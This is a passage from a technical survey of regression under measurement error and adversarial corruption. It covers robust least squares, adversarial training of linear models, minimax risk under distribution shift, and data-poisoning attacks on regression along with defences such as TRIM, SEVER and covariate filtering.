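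In simulations with curved relations and unreliable questionnaires, a network trained on single best guesses recovered the curve less accurately than one trained on the true traits. The method closed about four fifths of that gap. As Song and Hong's theory predicts, it did not improve predictions of the outcome from the answers. The method depends on a correct model of how the answers reflect the trait. Song and Hong also applied it to a real personality questionnaire, but that model fitted poorly and the traits explained only about 5% of the variation in the outcome. Nobody knows the true curve for those data, so this test could not show whether the method recovered it. They left a direct comparison with LatentNN to future research.

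## 1997 to 2026: training against the worst perturbation of every input

Deming regression and LatentNN move each recorded input, which noise has presumably displaced, to a place where it fits the model better. An analyst can instead choose the parameters that minimize the worst misfit that small movements of the inputs could cause. This requires a limit on the size of the input errors, but no assumption about their distribution. Laurent El Ghaoui and Hervé Lebret developed the idea for linear models in 1997, under the name robust least squares.

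### Robust least squares

Let X be the table of recorded inputs, with a row for each data point and a column for each input, and let y be the list of outputs. In the simplest version, the analyst assumes that the true table is X + Δ, where the errors in Δ are unknown but the square root of the sum of their squares is at most ρ.

For coefficients b, the errors change the list of residuals from y − Xb to y − Xb − Δb. The length of Δb is at most ρ‖b‖₂, and an adversary reaches this limit by pointing Δb in exactly the opposite direction to the residuals. The residuals can therefore have a length of up to

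‖y − Xb‖₂ + ρ‖b‖₂,

and robust least squares chooses b to make this as small as possible. The result resembles ridge regression, except that neither length is squared.

Take the four points from the first section, measured from their averages, so that the inputs are −2, −1, 1 and 2 and y = 2x. Lowering the slope from 2 to 2 − t increases the length of the residual vector by t√10 and reduces the penalty by tρ. The best slope is therefore exactly 2 when ρ is below √10, or about 3.16, and exactly 0 when ρ is above it. Ridge regression would instead lower the slope gradually. At the threshold, the allowed perturbation is just large enough for the adversary to move all four inputs to zero, which would leave no information about the slope.

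Xu, Caramanis and Mannor later limited the errors in each column of X, which holds one input's values over all the data points, to a length of at most c. The adversary can then line up every column's errors with the residuals, which adds c‖b‖₁ to their length and makes the worst case ‖y − Xb‖₂ + c‖b‖₁. The square-root Lasso minimises this sum. Varying its penalty weight produces the same set of solutions as varying the Lasso's.

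The Lasso therefore guards against large residuals under input errors of a certain kind. This is consistent with Rosenbaum and Tsybakov's finding that small input errors make the Lasso unstable, because they asked whether it picks out the right coefficients. A model can fit tolerably on every nearby table of inputs and still have the wrong coefficients.

### The worst case for one data point

In the 2010s, researchers found that changing an image too slightly for a person to notice could make an accurate neural network misclassify it. Adversarial training became one of the main defences. Each training step searches for the shift of each input, within the perturbation radius r, that increases the loss most, then adjusts the weights to reduce the loss on the shifted inputs. This search is only approximate for a neural network but has an exact solution for a linear model. Ribeiro, Zachariah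 and Schön (2022), in *Surprises in adversarially-trained linear regression*, showed that adversarial training of a linear model is a robust least squares problem with a separate limit on the perturbation of each row of the table.

The derivation takes three steps. Let R = y − b·x be the residual at one data point.

1. Shifting the input by d changes the residual to R − b·d.
2. The largest possible size of b·d is r times the dual norm of b, written D(b) here. The dual norm is defined as the largest value of b·d over all shifts of size 1.
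3. The adversary can choose the sign of b·d, and picks the one that pushes the residual further from zero. Its size becomes |R| + rD(b).

The worst-case squared error is therefore

(|R| + rD(b))².

The dual norm depends on how the analyst measures the size of a shift. If r limits the Euclidean distance the input moves, D(b) is ‖b‖₂. If the adversary may change every coordinate of the input by up to r (an ℓ∞ perturbation), D(b) is ‖b‖₁. With coefficients (3, −4) and r = 0.1, the adversary can increase the residual's size by up to 0.5 in the first case and 0.7 in the second. *Regularization properties of adversarially-trained linear regression* (Ribeiro, Bach and colleagues, 2023) builds its analysis on this identity and extends it to other convex losses, including the logistic loss.

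Multiplying out the square and averaging over the data gives

average of R² + 2rD(b) × average of |R| + r²D(b)².

When the perturbation is limited in Euclidean distance, the last term is the penalty that random noise of standard deviation r would add. Random noise adds no middle term because its cross terms average to zero, but an adversary makes each one positive. For small r, the middle term is much larger than the last unless the model already fits almost perfectly.

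Nonlinear models behave similarly when the radius r is small. Xie and Huo (2025), in *Asymptotic Behavior of Adversarial Training Estimator under ℓ∞-Perturbation*, show that the average worst-case loss is approximately the ordinary loss plus r times the average dual norm of the loss's gradient with respect to the input. This penalty is proportional to the radius, while the penalty for adding random noise is proportional to the square of the noise's standard deviation and so shrinks faster as the perturbations get smaller.

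### The slope under attack

Suppose that y = 2x holds exactly and the inputs are normal with mean 0 and variance 1. If the model has slope b, between 0 and 2, the residual is (2 − b)x. The average of |x| is √(2/π), or about 0.80, so with unlimited data adversarial training minimises

(2 − b)² + 2r × 0.80 × b(2 − b) + r²b².

Consider lowering the slope slightly, from 2 to 2 − t. The first term hardly changes, because it is t². The middle term rises by about 4r × 0.80 × t and the last falls by about 4r²t. Lowering the slope therefore pays only if r exceeds 0.80, and below that radius the fitted slope is exactly 2. Above it, setting the derivative to zero gives

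b = 2(1 − 0.80r) / (1 − 1.60r + r²),

which is 1 at r = 1 and reaches 0 at r = √(π/2), or about 1.25.

Output noise removes this initial protection. If the outputs carry normal noise of variance 1, the residuals have variance (2 − b)² + 1, which is still 1 at the true slope. Lowering the slope slightly from there barely increases the average |R| but reduces the D(b) that multiplies it, so the slope begins to fall as soon as r is above zero. The next table compares adversarial training with ordinary least squares on inputs with random classical noise. Output noise does not affect the least-squares slope.

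| Radius, or standard deviation of random noise | Adversarial training, exact outputs | Adversarial training, output noise of variance 1 | Least squares, random input noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2.00 | 1.91 | 1.98 |
| 0.5 | 2.00 | 1.46 | 1.60 |
| 0.9 | 1.51 | 0.64 | 1.10 |
| 1.0 | 1.00 | 0.35 | 1.00 |
| 1.3 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.74 |

When the outputs are noisy and the radius is 0.1, the middle term makes the bias more than four times as large as that from random noise of the same size.

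Javanmard, Soltanolkotabi and Hassani (2020), in *Precise Tradeoffs in Adversarial Training for Linear Regression*, derived the general formula for independent normal inputs and a limit on the ordinary distance. The fitted coefficients approach β/(1 + γ), where γ depends on the radius, the output noise and the length of β. All the coefficients shrink by the same proportion, so their ratios are still correct. For inputs with covariance matrix Σx, Xing (2023), in *Adversarial Training with Generated Data in High-Dimensional Regression*, gives a solution of the form

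(Σx + αI)⁻¹ Σx β,

where I is the identity matrix and α is a number that grows with the radius. This is the formula for classical noise of variance α in every input. Adversarial training on clean data therefore produces the same coefficients as least squares on noisy data. In the example, a radius of 0.5 is equivalent to a noise variance of 0.37, not 0.25. With correlated inputs, it also has the same side effect, since an input that does nothing can get a non-zero coefficient.

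### Resemblance to ridge regression and the Lasso

Adversarial training behaves much like ridge regression when the limit is on the ordinary distance, and much like the Lasso when it is an ℓ∞ limit. The reason is easiest to see in a special case that Ribeiro, Bach and colleagues analyse. Suppose the outputs are positive, the inputs average zero, the model has no intercept, and the coefficients are small enough for every residual to be positive. Then the average of |R| equals the average output, whatever the coefficients are. The penalty depends only on the size of b, so adversarial training gives the same solution as ridge regression or the Lasso with some suitable penalty weight. For inputs distributed symmetrically around zero, a similar relation holds approximately without these restrictions on the outputs.

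Ribeiro, Zachariah and Schön compared the methods on records of 442 diabetes patients, using ten measurements, such as age, blood pressure and body mass index, to predict disease progression a year later. As the radius grew, ℓ∞ adversarial training set coefficients to zero in nearly the same pattern as the Lasso. When the limit was on Euclidean distance instead, the coefficients at first followed those of ridge regression, but at a radius of about 0.3 they all fell abruptly to zero, while the ridge coefficients declined slowly.

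Ribeiro and colleagues calculated the radius at which this happens. Adversarial training sets every coefficient to zero if and only if

r ≥ ‖Xᵀy‖ / ‖y‖₁,

where Xᵀy lists the sums of each input times the output, ‖y‖₁ is the sum of the absolute outputs, and the norm in the numerator is the one that limits the shifts. In the example without output noise, the average of xy is 2 and the average of |y| is 1.60, which gives the 1.25 found above. Output noise of variance 1 raises the average of |y| to 1.78 and lowers the threshold to 1.12.

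There is another threshold at the small end. An overparametrised model, which has more coefficients than data points, usually has many exact fits. Below a certain radius, adversarial training chooses the exact fit with the smallest D(b), and changing the radius does not change the solution. The threshold is

1 / (n × the largest absolute entry of a),

where a is the list of n numbers that makes a·y as large as possible while the norm of Xᵀa stays at or below 1.

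In an example with one data point, the input x has length 1 and the output is 1. For coefficients b = tx, the worst-case error is |1 − t| + r|t|. Lowering t from 1 toward 0 raises the first term by one unit for every r units it takes off the second, so the best t is exactly 1 if r is below 1 and exactly 0 if r is above 1. Ridge regression with penalty weight λ would give t = 1/(1 + λ), which equals 1 only when λ = 0.

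The same effect kept the slope at 2 up to a radius of 0.80, since the true line passed through every point. In overparametrised models, though, the exact fit generally fits the noise in the outputs too, so a small radius leaves the overfitted solution unchanged. In simulations with 60 data points and 200 inputs, Ribeiro and colleagues saw the training error fall abruptly to zero at the predicted radius, whereas under ridge regression and the Lasso it approached zero gradually. The threshold rose as they added inputs, so larger models needed a larger radius before adversarial training did more than choose the smallest exact fit.

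The amount of shrinkage is easier to choose in adversarial training than in the Lasso. The right penalty weight for the Lasso depends on the standard deviation of the output noise, which the analyst usually doesn't know. In the adversarial loss, the penalty is multiplied by the average of |R|, which grows with the noise. Ribeiro and colleagues proved a bound on the prediction error for a radius proportional to √(log p / n), where p is the number of inputs, so the analyst can set the radius without knowing the noise level. On genetic data from wheat, adversarial training with a radius based on this rule predicted about as well as a Lasso tuned by cross-validation. The bound applies to predictions at the training inputs and does not guarantee accurate coefficients.

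### Letting the radius shrink

A fixed radius leaves an asymptotic bias. If the radius shrinks as the sample grows, the estimates converge to the true coefficients, but how fast it shrinks determines whether the remaining error matters. Xie and Huo set the radius to r = η/n^γ, where n is the sample size and η and γ are positive, and derived the distribution of the estimates for ℓ∞ perturbations in linear, logistic and related models.

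In linear regression with independent standard normal inputs and output noise of standard deviation σ, a small radius pulls each non-zero coefficient towards zero by about 0.80rσ. The random error of an ordinary estimate is about σ/√n. Comparing the two gives three cases:

- If γ is above 1/2, the pull shrinks faster than the random error, and in large samples the estimates behave like those from ordinary training.
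- If γ is exactly 1/2, the pull and the random error shrink at the same rate, so the estimates are off-centre however large the sample is.
- If γ is below 1/2, the pull dominates, and the estimates converge more slowly than 1/√n.

Xie and Huo call the middle case biased, although the estimates are still consistent in the sense used here. With η = 1, the bias is 0.80 standard errors, so a nominal 95% confidence interval around the estimate would contain the true coefficient only about 87% of the time.

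The middle case, however, has the advantage of being the only one that gives a truly zero coefficient a lasting chance of being estimated as exactly zero. Even then, the estimated set of non-zero coefficients stays wrong with positive probability.

Xie and Huo's adaptive version removes both defects by giving the adversary a different limit for each input:

1. Fit the model in the ordinary way, which gives a preliminary coefficient for every input.
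2. Train adversarially, allowing each input to move by up to r divided by the absolute value of its preliminary coefficient.

An input with a coefficient near zero may then move a long way and is penalized heavily, while an important input can hardly move. Suppose n = 10,000, η = 1, γ = 2/3 and the output noise has variance 1, so that r is about 0.002. An input with a preliminary coefficient of 2 can move by only 0.001, which lowers its coefficient by about 0.0009, less than a tenth of the standard error of 0.01. An irrelevant input whose preliminary coefficient is 0.01 by chance can move by 0.2, which makes the penalty large enough to set its coefficient to zero. For any γ between 1/2 and 1, as n grows, the bias becomes negligible compared with the standard error, and the probability of finding exactly the right non-zero coefficients approaches 1.

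Xie and Huo measured the distance between the estimated and true coefficients in a simulated linear regression with ten inputs, three of them relevant.

| Method | Error with 100 points | Error with 1,000 points |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training, γ = 1/3 | 0.57 | 0.24 |
| Adversarial training, γ = 1/2 | 0.24 | 0.05 |
| Adversarial training, γ = 1 | 0.09 | 0.03 |
| Adaptive version, γ = 2/3 | 0.16 | 0.03 |

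The order agrees with the theory for large samples, but with 100 points the adaptive version was less accurate than ordinary adversarial training with a very small radius. Xie and Huo used the first n points of the same simulated data for each sample size n, so small differences may be due to chance.

The correction does not give an analyst both unbiased coefficients and protection against a fixed threat. If an attacker can always move inputs by 0.5, a model trained with a radius of 0.002 has almost no defence. The training inputs in this theory are clean, so ordinary least squares is already consistent. The adaptive version improves on it by finding the irrelevant inputs, which reduces random error.

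### What protection costs

With a fixed radius, adversarial training biases the estimates but improves predictions under attack. In the example with output noise of variance 1 and a radius of 0.5, the true slope of 2 has a mean squared error of 3.60 when an attacker shifts every future input in the worst direction, while the adversarially trained slope of 1.46 has an error of 3.15. Without an attack, the errors are 1.00 and 1.29, respectively.

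Javanmard and colleagues proved that more data or computing power cannot remove this conflict in linear regression with normal inputs. They calculated the lowest error under attack that any linear model can achieve at each level of ordinary error. Adversarial training approaches this limit as the amount of data per coefficient grows, and the analyst chooses a point along the limit by varying the training radius. In the example, every slope between 1.46 and 2 is a reasonable compromise, depending on how likely an attack is.

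The conflict can disappear when data are scarce. Javanmard and colleagues found that with fewer data points than coefficients, a moderate radius also reduced the error on clean inputs, because shrinkage made the estimates less variable. With ten data points per coefficient, this benefit had almost disappeared, and a larger radius soon increased the error. Added noise helps in small samples for the same reason: it reduces variance at the expense of some bias.

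Unlabelled inputs can also help. Xing studied a two-stage method that fits a ridge regression to the labelled data, uses it to generate outputs for the unlabelled inputs, and then trains adversarially on these. In simulations with many inputs per labelled point, this gave a lower error under attack than adversarial training on the labelled data alone. The ridge penalty that made the first-stage model most accurate on clean data was too weak for the second stage. With 50 labelled points and 200 inputs, the best penalty was close to zero without an attack, about 1 at a radius of 0.3 and about 3 at a radius of 0.5.

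### When the training inputs have already moved

So far, the analyst has had clean training data and the adversary has been hypothetical. In another setting, someone moves every input slightly before the analyst receives it. Statisticians usually limit such changes with the Wasserstein distance, the smallest average distance that points must travel to turn one distribution into another. Because the limit applies to the average, a few points can move far if the others move less, which a perturbation radius would not allow.

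Chao and Dobriban (2023), in *Statistical Estimation Under Distribution Shift*, calculated the minimax risk when the root-mean-square movement is at most m. The minimax risk is the smallest worst-case mean squared error that any estimator can achieve.

The simplest task is to estimate an average from n readings with standard deviation σ. If an adversary adds the same amount to every reading, the minimax risk is

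m² + σ²/n.

If the adversary can see the whole sample and coordinate the changes, the risk is (m + σ/√n)², because he can push the sample average further in whichever direction it has already erred. With σ = 10 and m = 2, the two risks are 5 and 9 for 100 readings, and about 4.0 and 4.4 for 10,000. More data brings both closer to m² = 4 but cannot reduce them below it.

The floor exists because some shifts cannot be detected from the data. If a miscalibrated cuff adds 2 mm Hg to every reading, the data look exactly like those from a population whose blood pressure is 2 mm Hg higher, so any estimator gives the same answer in both cases. The sample average is exactly optimal at every m, even though a few extreme readings can make it badly wrong. The median, the usual remedy for outliers, would not help because it also moves by 2 mm Hg.

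Shifts do sometimes change which estimator is best, though. When readings are spread evenly over an interval of known width and none are shifted, the midpoint between the lowest and highest readings is the most accurate estimate of the interval's centre. Shifting only those two readings can displace the midpoint, so Chao and Dobriban recommend switching to the average once m exceeds roughly 1/n.

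Chao and Dobriban's result for regression assumes that an adversary shifts the outputs and that the analyst knows the inputs exactly. Least squares is again exactly optimal for prediction, with a minimax risk of (m + σ√(p/n))² for p coefficients. For estimating the coefficients, its worst-case mean squared error is at most four times the minimum. Unlike random output noise, a deliberate shift can bias the slope. For example, if the inputs have mean 0 and variance 1, an adversary with m = 0.5 can change y = 2x to y = 2.5x, so that the data still lie exactly on a straight line but with the wrong slope.

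Moving the inputs can do the same. Suppose the recorded inputs w have variance 1, the outputs are exactly y = 2w, and the adversary may have moved the inputs by a root-mean-square distance of up to 0.5. If the true slope is β, the true inputs must be 2w/β, so the adversary moved them by |2/β − 1|. This is at most 0.5 for every β from 1.33 to 4. The analyst cannot rule out any of these slopes without outside information, such as the variance of the true inputs. An estimate of 2.67, the middle of the range, may be wrong by up to 1.33, and any other estimate may be wrong by more.

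Zhu, Jiao and Steinhardt turned this reasoning into a general method in *Generalized Resilience and Robust Statistics* (2019). They also let the inputs of a regression be both random and perturbed. From a family of distributions that the analyst considers possible for the clean data, their estimator picks the one closest to the recorded distribution. According to Chao and Dobriban, with unlimited data its error is within a constant factor of the smallest possible. That smallest error depends on how much the parameter can differ between two members of the family that the adversary could make look alike. A narrower family has fewer such pairs and so less unavoidable bias. Their condition on the family is weaker than assuming a normal distribution, and they were the first to obtain good guarantees against Wasserstein shifts under natural assumptions.

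**Unknown distributions.** The unavoidable error can be larger when the analyst wants the shape of a distribution rather than just its average. Chao and Dobriban studied how well one can estimate a distribution's density, the height of its curve, at a single point. For a curve in one variable with two derivatives, their first results put the unavoidable squared error between the orders of m^1.6 and m. *Solving a Research Problem in Mathematical Statistics with AI Assistance* (Dobriban, 2025) reports the exact order, m^(8/7). If m is 0.01, the earlier limits are about 0.0006 and 0.01, and the new figure is about 0.005, ignoring constant factors.

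Dobriban obtained the result with GPT-5 Pro, which suggested a sharper bound on the bias and a technique from optimal transport that was new to him. It also gave wrong references and skipped details that sometimes took him days to fill in. He estimates that the work took weeks instead of months.

The best estimator is again an ordinary one that averages over nearby data points, and the only change needed is a wider neighbourhood when m is large. With 10,000 points, shifts start to matter when m exceeds roughly 0.002. With enough data, deconvolution can remove random noise of known distribution, but after a deliberate shift the error stays above the floor even with unlimited data.

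### Why adversarial training does not undo a shift

Adversarial training protects predictions against future shifts, but it does not recover the true parameters from inputs that an adversary has already shifted. The next table uses the relation y = 2x again, with standard normal inputs and output noise of variance 1. In the last two rows, an adversary has stretched or compressed the recorded inputs, moving them by a root-mean-square distance of 0.5. The analyst then trains on these inputs with a radius of 0.5.

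| Recorded inputs | Least squares | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| Correct (w = x) | 2.00 | 1.46 |
| Stretched (w = 1.5x) | 1.33 | 1.12 |
| Compressed (w = 0.5x) | 4.00 | 0.70 |

When the adversary stretched the inputs, least squares gave too low a slope, and adversarial training lowered it further. When the adversary compressed them, least squares gave too high a slope, and adversarial training lowered it to far below the correct value. Adversarial training shrinks the slope in every case because it has no information about what the adversary did. It calculates the shifts that would most increase the current model's error, which need not resemble the real ones.

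Adversarial training shifts the inputs to enlarge the residuals, which flattens the fitted slope, so using it to correct attenuation from classical noise would add to the bias. Deming regression and LatentNN shift the inputs to reduce the residuals, which usually makes the slope steeper. Deming regression would not correct the bias from the compressed inputs, however, because it assumes random errors and would raise a slope that is already too high.

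An analyst who wants the true slope has to find out how the adversary changed the inputs. A validation sample could show that the recorded values are 1.5 times the true ones, and dividing the recorded values by 1.5 would then correct the slope. This works only if the adversary treated the validated points like the others, so the analyst should choose the validation sample at random after the adversary has finished.

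## 2013 to 2026: corrupted training inputs and robust estimation

Under contamination, most of the data is correct, so the analyst can try to find the bad records or limit their influence. Statisticians first studied this problem because of clerical errors and faulty instruments. It became a security problem once companies trained models on data that strangers could add to, for example by opening fake accounts.

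### Leverage and breakdown

In 1964 the Swiss statistician Peter Huber proposed a loss that grows more slowly than the squared residual, so that a few bad outputs cannot dominate the fit. For a residual R and a threshold γ, it is

R²/2 if |R| ≤ γ, and γ|R| − γ²/2 otherwise.

Each point contributes its input times the derivative of the loss to the gradient for the slope. Huber's loss caps that derivative at γ, but an adversary can still make the input arbitrarily large.

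A line through the origin fitted to 100 clean points, half at x = 1, y = 2 and half at x = −1, y = −2, has a slope of 2. The squared inputs add up to 100. The table shows what happens when an adversary adds one point. Its last column uses least trimmed squares, which Peter Rousseeuw proposed in 1984. This method discards a set number of points, here one, chosen so that the rest fit a line as closely as possible.

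| Added point (x, y) | Least squares | Huber's loss, γ = 1 | Least trimmed squares |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, −1000) | −7.92 | 1.99 | 2.00 |
| (10, −20) | 0.00 | 1.90 | 2.00 |
| (1000, −2000) | −2.00 | −2.00 | 2.00 |

Huber's loss works well against the extreme output in the first row. In the last row, the added point can pull on the line with a force of up to 1,000, compared with at most 100 for the 100 clean points combined, so the line passes almost exactly through the added point.

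A point's leverage measures how far its inputs lie from those of the other points, and so how strongly it can pull the fit. For a line through the origin, leverage is the point's squared input divided by the sum of all the squared inputs, including its own. The three added points have leverages of 0.01, 0.5 and 0.9999.

The breakdown point of an estimator is the smallest fraction of the data that an adversary must corrupt to push the estimate arbitrarily far from the truth. For least squares and Huber's loss, one point with corrupted inputs is enough, so the breakdown point approaches zero as the dataset grows. For least trimmed squares, the breakdown point can be close to one half, but an exact search has to consider every set of points it might discard, and there are about 10⁸⁵ ways to discard 50 points out of 1,000.

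Least trimmed squares discards the points whose removal gives the best fit. *The Trimmed Lasso* (2017) contrasts this with robust fits such as the Lasso, which guard against the worst shifts of the inputs.

### What one added point can do

The effect of an added point on least squares has a simple formula. Let S be the sum of the squared clean inputs and b the clean slope, so that the products xy add up to Sb. A new point (x₀, y₀) adds x₀² to the first sum and x₀y₀ to the second. The new slope is therefore

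(Sb + x₀y₀) / (S + x₀²) = b + x₀(y₀ − bx₀) / (S + x₀²).

With S = 100, b = 2 and the point (10, −20), the new slope is 2 + 10 × (−40)/200 = 0. The new slope is also a weighted average of the clean slope and the slope of the line from the origin to the new point, where the second slope's weight is the leverage. Here the leverage is 1/2, so the average is half of 2 plus half of −2. A point at (10, 20) has the same leverage but lies on the true line, so adding it does not change the slope.

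More clean data dilutes a single bad point. With 10,000 clean points, the same addition lowers the slope only to 1.96. But if the adversary adds one such point for every 100 clean ones, the slope stays at 0 however large the dataset becomes, an asymptotic bias of −2.

Li, Lai and Cui (2020), in *Optimal Feature Manipulation Attacks Against Linear Regression*, start from the version of this formula for several inputs. If X is the table of clean inputs, β the list of clean coefficients and A the inverse of XᵀX, the new coefficients are

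β + A x₀ (y₀ − x₀·β) / (1 + x₀ᵀA x₀).

Li and colleagues considered an attacker who sees all the data and adds one point whose inputs and output, treated as one vector, have at most a given length. They found the point that changes a chosen coefficient most. In the example, (10, −20) has length 22.4, and the point of that length that changes the slope most is about (14.5, −17.0), which lowers the slope to −0.15.

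They tested the attack on 536 records of Istanbul Stock Exchange returns, predicted from seven international indexes. One designed point changed the targeted coefficient greatly, and much more than the most effective of 10,000 random points of the same length. It also visibly changed two untargeted coefficients, which might reveal the attack.

An attacker can avoid this side effect by choosing an x₀ for which A x₀ has only one nonzero entry, because the formula moves the coefficients in the direction A x₀. Suppose 100 clean points have two inputs with mean 0, variance 1 and a correlation of 0.6, and both coefficients are 1. Adding a point with inputs (10, 6) and output −4 changes the coefficients to (0, 1). Its second input is 0.6 times its first, as it would be on average in a genuine record, so the point adds no evidence about the second coefficient.

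Li and colleagues treated the general task as a trade-off between changing one coefficient and preserving the others, and solved it with a sequence of convex approximations. On the stock data, a point of length 1 reduced the sixth coefficient to zero and left the other six unchanged.

**Changing the existing inputs.** Their strongest attacker adds a rank-one matrix to the table of inputs, moving every record along the same direction by an amount he chooses for each. This includes changing a single entry, record or column. The size of the attack is the square root of the sum of the squared changes. Once it reaches the smallest singular value of the table, he can make a coefficient as large as he likes.

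With one input, the smallest singular value is √S, which is 10 for the 100 clean points. An attack of size 9 can shrink every input by 90%, which raises the slope from 2 to 20, and an attack of size 10 can reduce every input to zero. Inputs that nearly duplicate each other are much more vulnerable. For 100 records with two inputs of variance 1 and a correlation of 0.99, the smallest singular value is 1, and an attack of that size moves a typical record by only 0.1.

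Below this threshold, finding the best attack is a hard optimisation problem. Li and colleagues alternated between choosing the direction and the amounts. On the stock data, this method lowered the target coefficient further than gradient descent and converged several orders of magnitude faster. Gradient descent became unstable with large steps when the attack size was close to the threshold.

### Trimming the products

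With many inputs and few records, even finding the relevant inputs is difficult under contamination. Chen, Caramanis and Mannor (2013), in *Robust High Dimensional Sparse Regression and Matching Pursuit*, proved that one corrupted record can make a broad class of convex methods fail at this, including the Lasso combined with Huber's loss. The adversary picks as many irrelevant inputs as there are relevant ones, then creates a record in which the relevant inputs are zero, the chosen inputs are huge, and the output is exactly what the chosen inputs would predict if they had the true coefficients of the relevant ones. Any fit that uses only the relevant inputs then has an enormous error on this record.

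Their own method starts from a fact about uncorrelated inputs with mean 0 and variance 1: the average product of an input with the output equals that input's coefficient. It has four steps:

1. For each input, multiply its value by the output in every record.
2. Discard the n₁ products of largest size, where n₁ is an upper limit on the number of corrupted records.
3. Average the remaining products.
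4. Keep the k inputs with the largest averages, which serve as the estimated coefficients, and set the rest to zero.

In the example with 100 clean points, every clean product is 2 and the point (1000, −2000) has a product of −2,000,000. Discarding the product largest in magnitude recovers the slope of 2. A corrupted product remains only if its magnitude is no larger than that of some discarded clean product, so its effect is limited.

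With n clean records and p inputs, the method finds the right inputs if n₁/n is below a constant times 1/(√k log p), the non-zero coefficients are large enough and n is large compared with k log p. The error in the coefficients is at most of the order of

√(‖β‖² + σ²) × [√(k log p / n) + (n₁/n) √k log p],

where σ is the standard deviation of the output noise. The first term in the brackets shrinks with more data and the second does not. The clean inputs must be independent of one another, with tails no heavier than a normal distribution's. If two inputs have a correlation of 0.6 and only the first matters, with a coefficient of 1, the second gets an average product of 0.6. The computing cost is low, since the method only multiplies and sorts.

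Chen and colleagues simulated 1,600 clean records with 4,000 inputs each, ten of them relevant. When more than about 4% of the records were corrupted, the Lasso and a convex method designed for corrupted outputs returned coefficients close to zero. First deleting the records with the most extreme inputs did not help much, because the adversary had spread the changes over many ordinary-looking values. Estimates based on trimmed products included more of the relevant inputs and had smaller errors.

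They also proved that searching every subset of records and inputs for the best fit can fail once about 3n/(k + 1) records are corrupted. Their guarantee covers more corrupted records than this only when many inputs are relevant. Ignoring constants, √k must exceed log p, which for 4,000 inputs means about 70 relevant ones.

The conference paper *Robust Sparse Regression under Adversarial Corruption* (2013) also used trimmed products in the Lasso and the Dantzig selector. *High Dimensional Robust Sparse Regression* (2018) presented the first efficient method that tolerates a constant fraction of corrupted records, regardless of the number of relevant inputs.

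### Trimming the records

Matthew Jagielski and colleagues proposed a simpler defence, TRIM, in *Manipulating Machine Learning* (2018). It approximates least trimmed squares without searching all the subsets:

1. Guess how many records are corrupted, and fit the model to a random subset that leaves out that many.
2. Calculate every record's loss under this model.
3. Refit the model to the records with the smallest losses, again leaving out the guessed number.
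4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the total loss stops falling.

TRIM requires only a series of ordinary fits. In every test, its prediction error was within 1% of the error of a model trained on clean data. This result is weaker evidence about the accuracy of the coefficients than about prediction.

TRIM can also converge to the wrong subset. Suppose the point (10, −20) is added to the 100 clean points and TRIM leaves out one point. If the first subset includes the bad point, the slope is close to 0, and the bad point has an absolute residual of about 20, compared with 2 for the clean points. TRIM then drops the bad point and recovers the slope of 2. If the bad point is instead (1000, −2000) and the first subset includes it, the slope is almost −2. The bad point's absolute residual is then 0.4, compared with 4 for the clean points, so TRIM keeps the bad point and discards a clean one at every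 step.

*Data Poisoning Attacks on Regression Learning and Corresponding Defenses* (2020) tested TRIM with guesses from 0% to 10% in step 1 and found that its success depends heavily on the guess. A guess that is too low leaves corrupted records in the data, and one that is too high removes good records that may contain information found nowhere else. Both mistakes increased the prediction error.

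### Looking at gradients

The point (1000, −2000) has a small residual because it has pulled the line toward itself, but its gradient is still large. The gradient of the squared loss at a point is x(bx − y), up to a factor of 2. At the least-squares slope, this is about −4 for each clean point and about 400 for the bad point. The gradients must sum to zero at the best fit, so the bad point's gradient has to offset those of all 100 clean points.

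SEVER, a method by Diakonikolas, Kamath and colleagues (2018), in *Sever*, uses this to find corrupted records:

1. Fit the model in the usual way.
2. Calculate the gradient of each record's loss with respect to the parameters, and subtract the average gradient.
3. Find the direction in which the gradients vary most, which is the top singular vector of the table of gradients.
4. Score each record by its squared gradient in that direction.
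5. If the scores add up to more than a threshold, draw a random cut-off between zero and the highest score, remove the records above it and start again.

With many parameters, the direction of the gradients matters more than their length. Clean gradients can be long but point in many directions, while the gradients of corrupted records have to point in similar directions to move the fit.

For linear regression, if the adversary corrupts a sufficiently small fraction ε of the records, the error in the coefficients is of order √ε and does not grow with the number of inputs d. The proof assumes that the clean inputs have bounded variances and fourth moments (averages of fourth powers) and that the output noise is independent of the inputs. It also requires a sample of order d⁵/ε², which is a billion records for ten inputs and 1% corruption, ignoring the constant. SEVER worked with far less data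 in practice. Each round computes one ordinary fit and one singular vector.

Diakonikolas and colleagues tested a simplified version of SEVER that runs for a fixed number of rounds and removes a fixed share of the records in each. To attack a drug-discovery dataset with 3,084 training records and 410 inputs, they chose outliers that cancelled the products of inputs and outputs in the clean data, as the point (10, −20) does in the example. With 10% corruption, SEVER had a mean squared error of 1.42, while the other defences had errors of 1.51 to 2.33. The error without corruption was 1.23.

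In a test on spam e-mail with 1% corruption, SEVER misclassified 7.4% of messages under the worst attack, while the other defences misclassified 13.4% to 20.5%. With 3% corruption, SEVER's worst error was 13.5%, because some bad records fitted the first model well and so had gradients of zero. SEVER could detect these records only after it had removed others, and adding a third round reduced the worst error on these attacks to 7.4%.

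These tests somewhat favoured all the defences. The experimenters used the true fraction of corrupted records to decide how many to remove, and they used clean data to choose the strength of the ridge penalty.

### Filtering the inputs first

Huber's loss fails only when inputs are extreme, so an analyst can remove the extreme inputs and then use it. Pensia, Jog and Loh (2020), in *Robust regression with covariate filtering*, worked out when this is enough. They assume that the clean inputs have mean 0, variance 1 and no correlation. An analyst who knows the true covariance matrix can always rescale the inputs to satisfy this. The method has three steps:

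1. Pair the records at random and replace each pair by its difference divided by √2. This makes the output noise symmetric and leaves the coefficients unchanged.
2. Find the direction in which the inputs vary most. If the variance there is well above 1, remove records at random, with a higher chance for those that lie far out in that direction, and repeat until no direction has excess variance.
3. Fit the remaining records with Huber's loss.

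Step 2 uses only the inputs, so a bad point cannot avoid detection by pulling the line towards itself. In the running example, adding (1000, −2000) raises the average squared input from 1 to about 9,900, and the filter removes it. The filter keeps (1, −1000) because its input is ordinary, but Huber's loss limits the damage from that point to 0.01.

If the clean inputs have bounded fourth moments, the error is of the order of

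γ × [√(p log p / n) + ε^(3/4)],

apart from a small term for the probability of failure. The fraction ε has to be below a fixed small constant, and the analyst needs only an upper limit on it. The sample must be at least of the order of p log p. Bounds on higher moments bring the power of ε closer to 1. If the analyst does not know the inputs' covariance matrix, the last term is √ε. Pensia and colleagues cite evidence that no efficient algorithm of a common type can do much better with fewer than about p² records.

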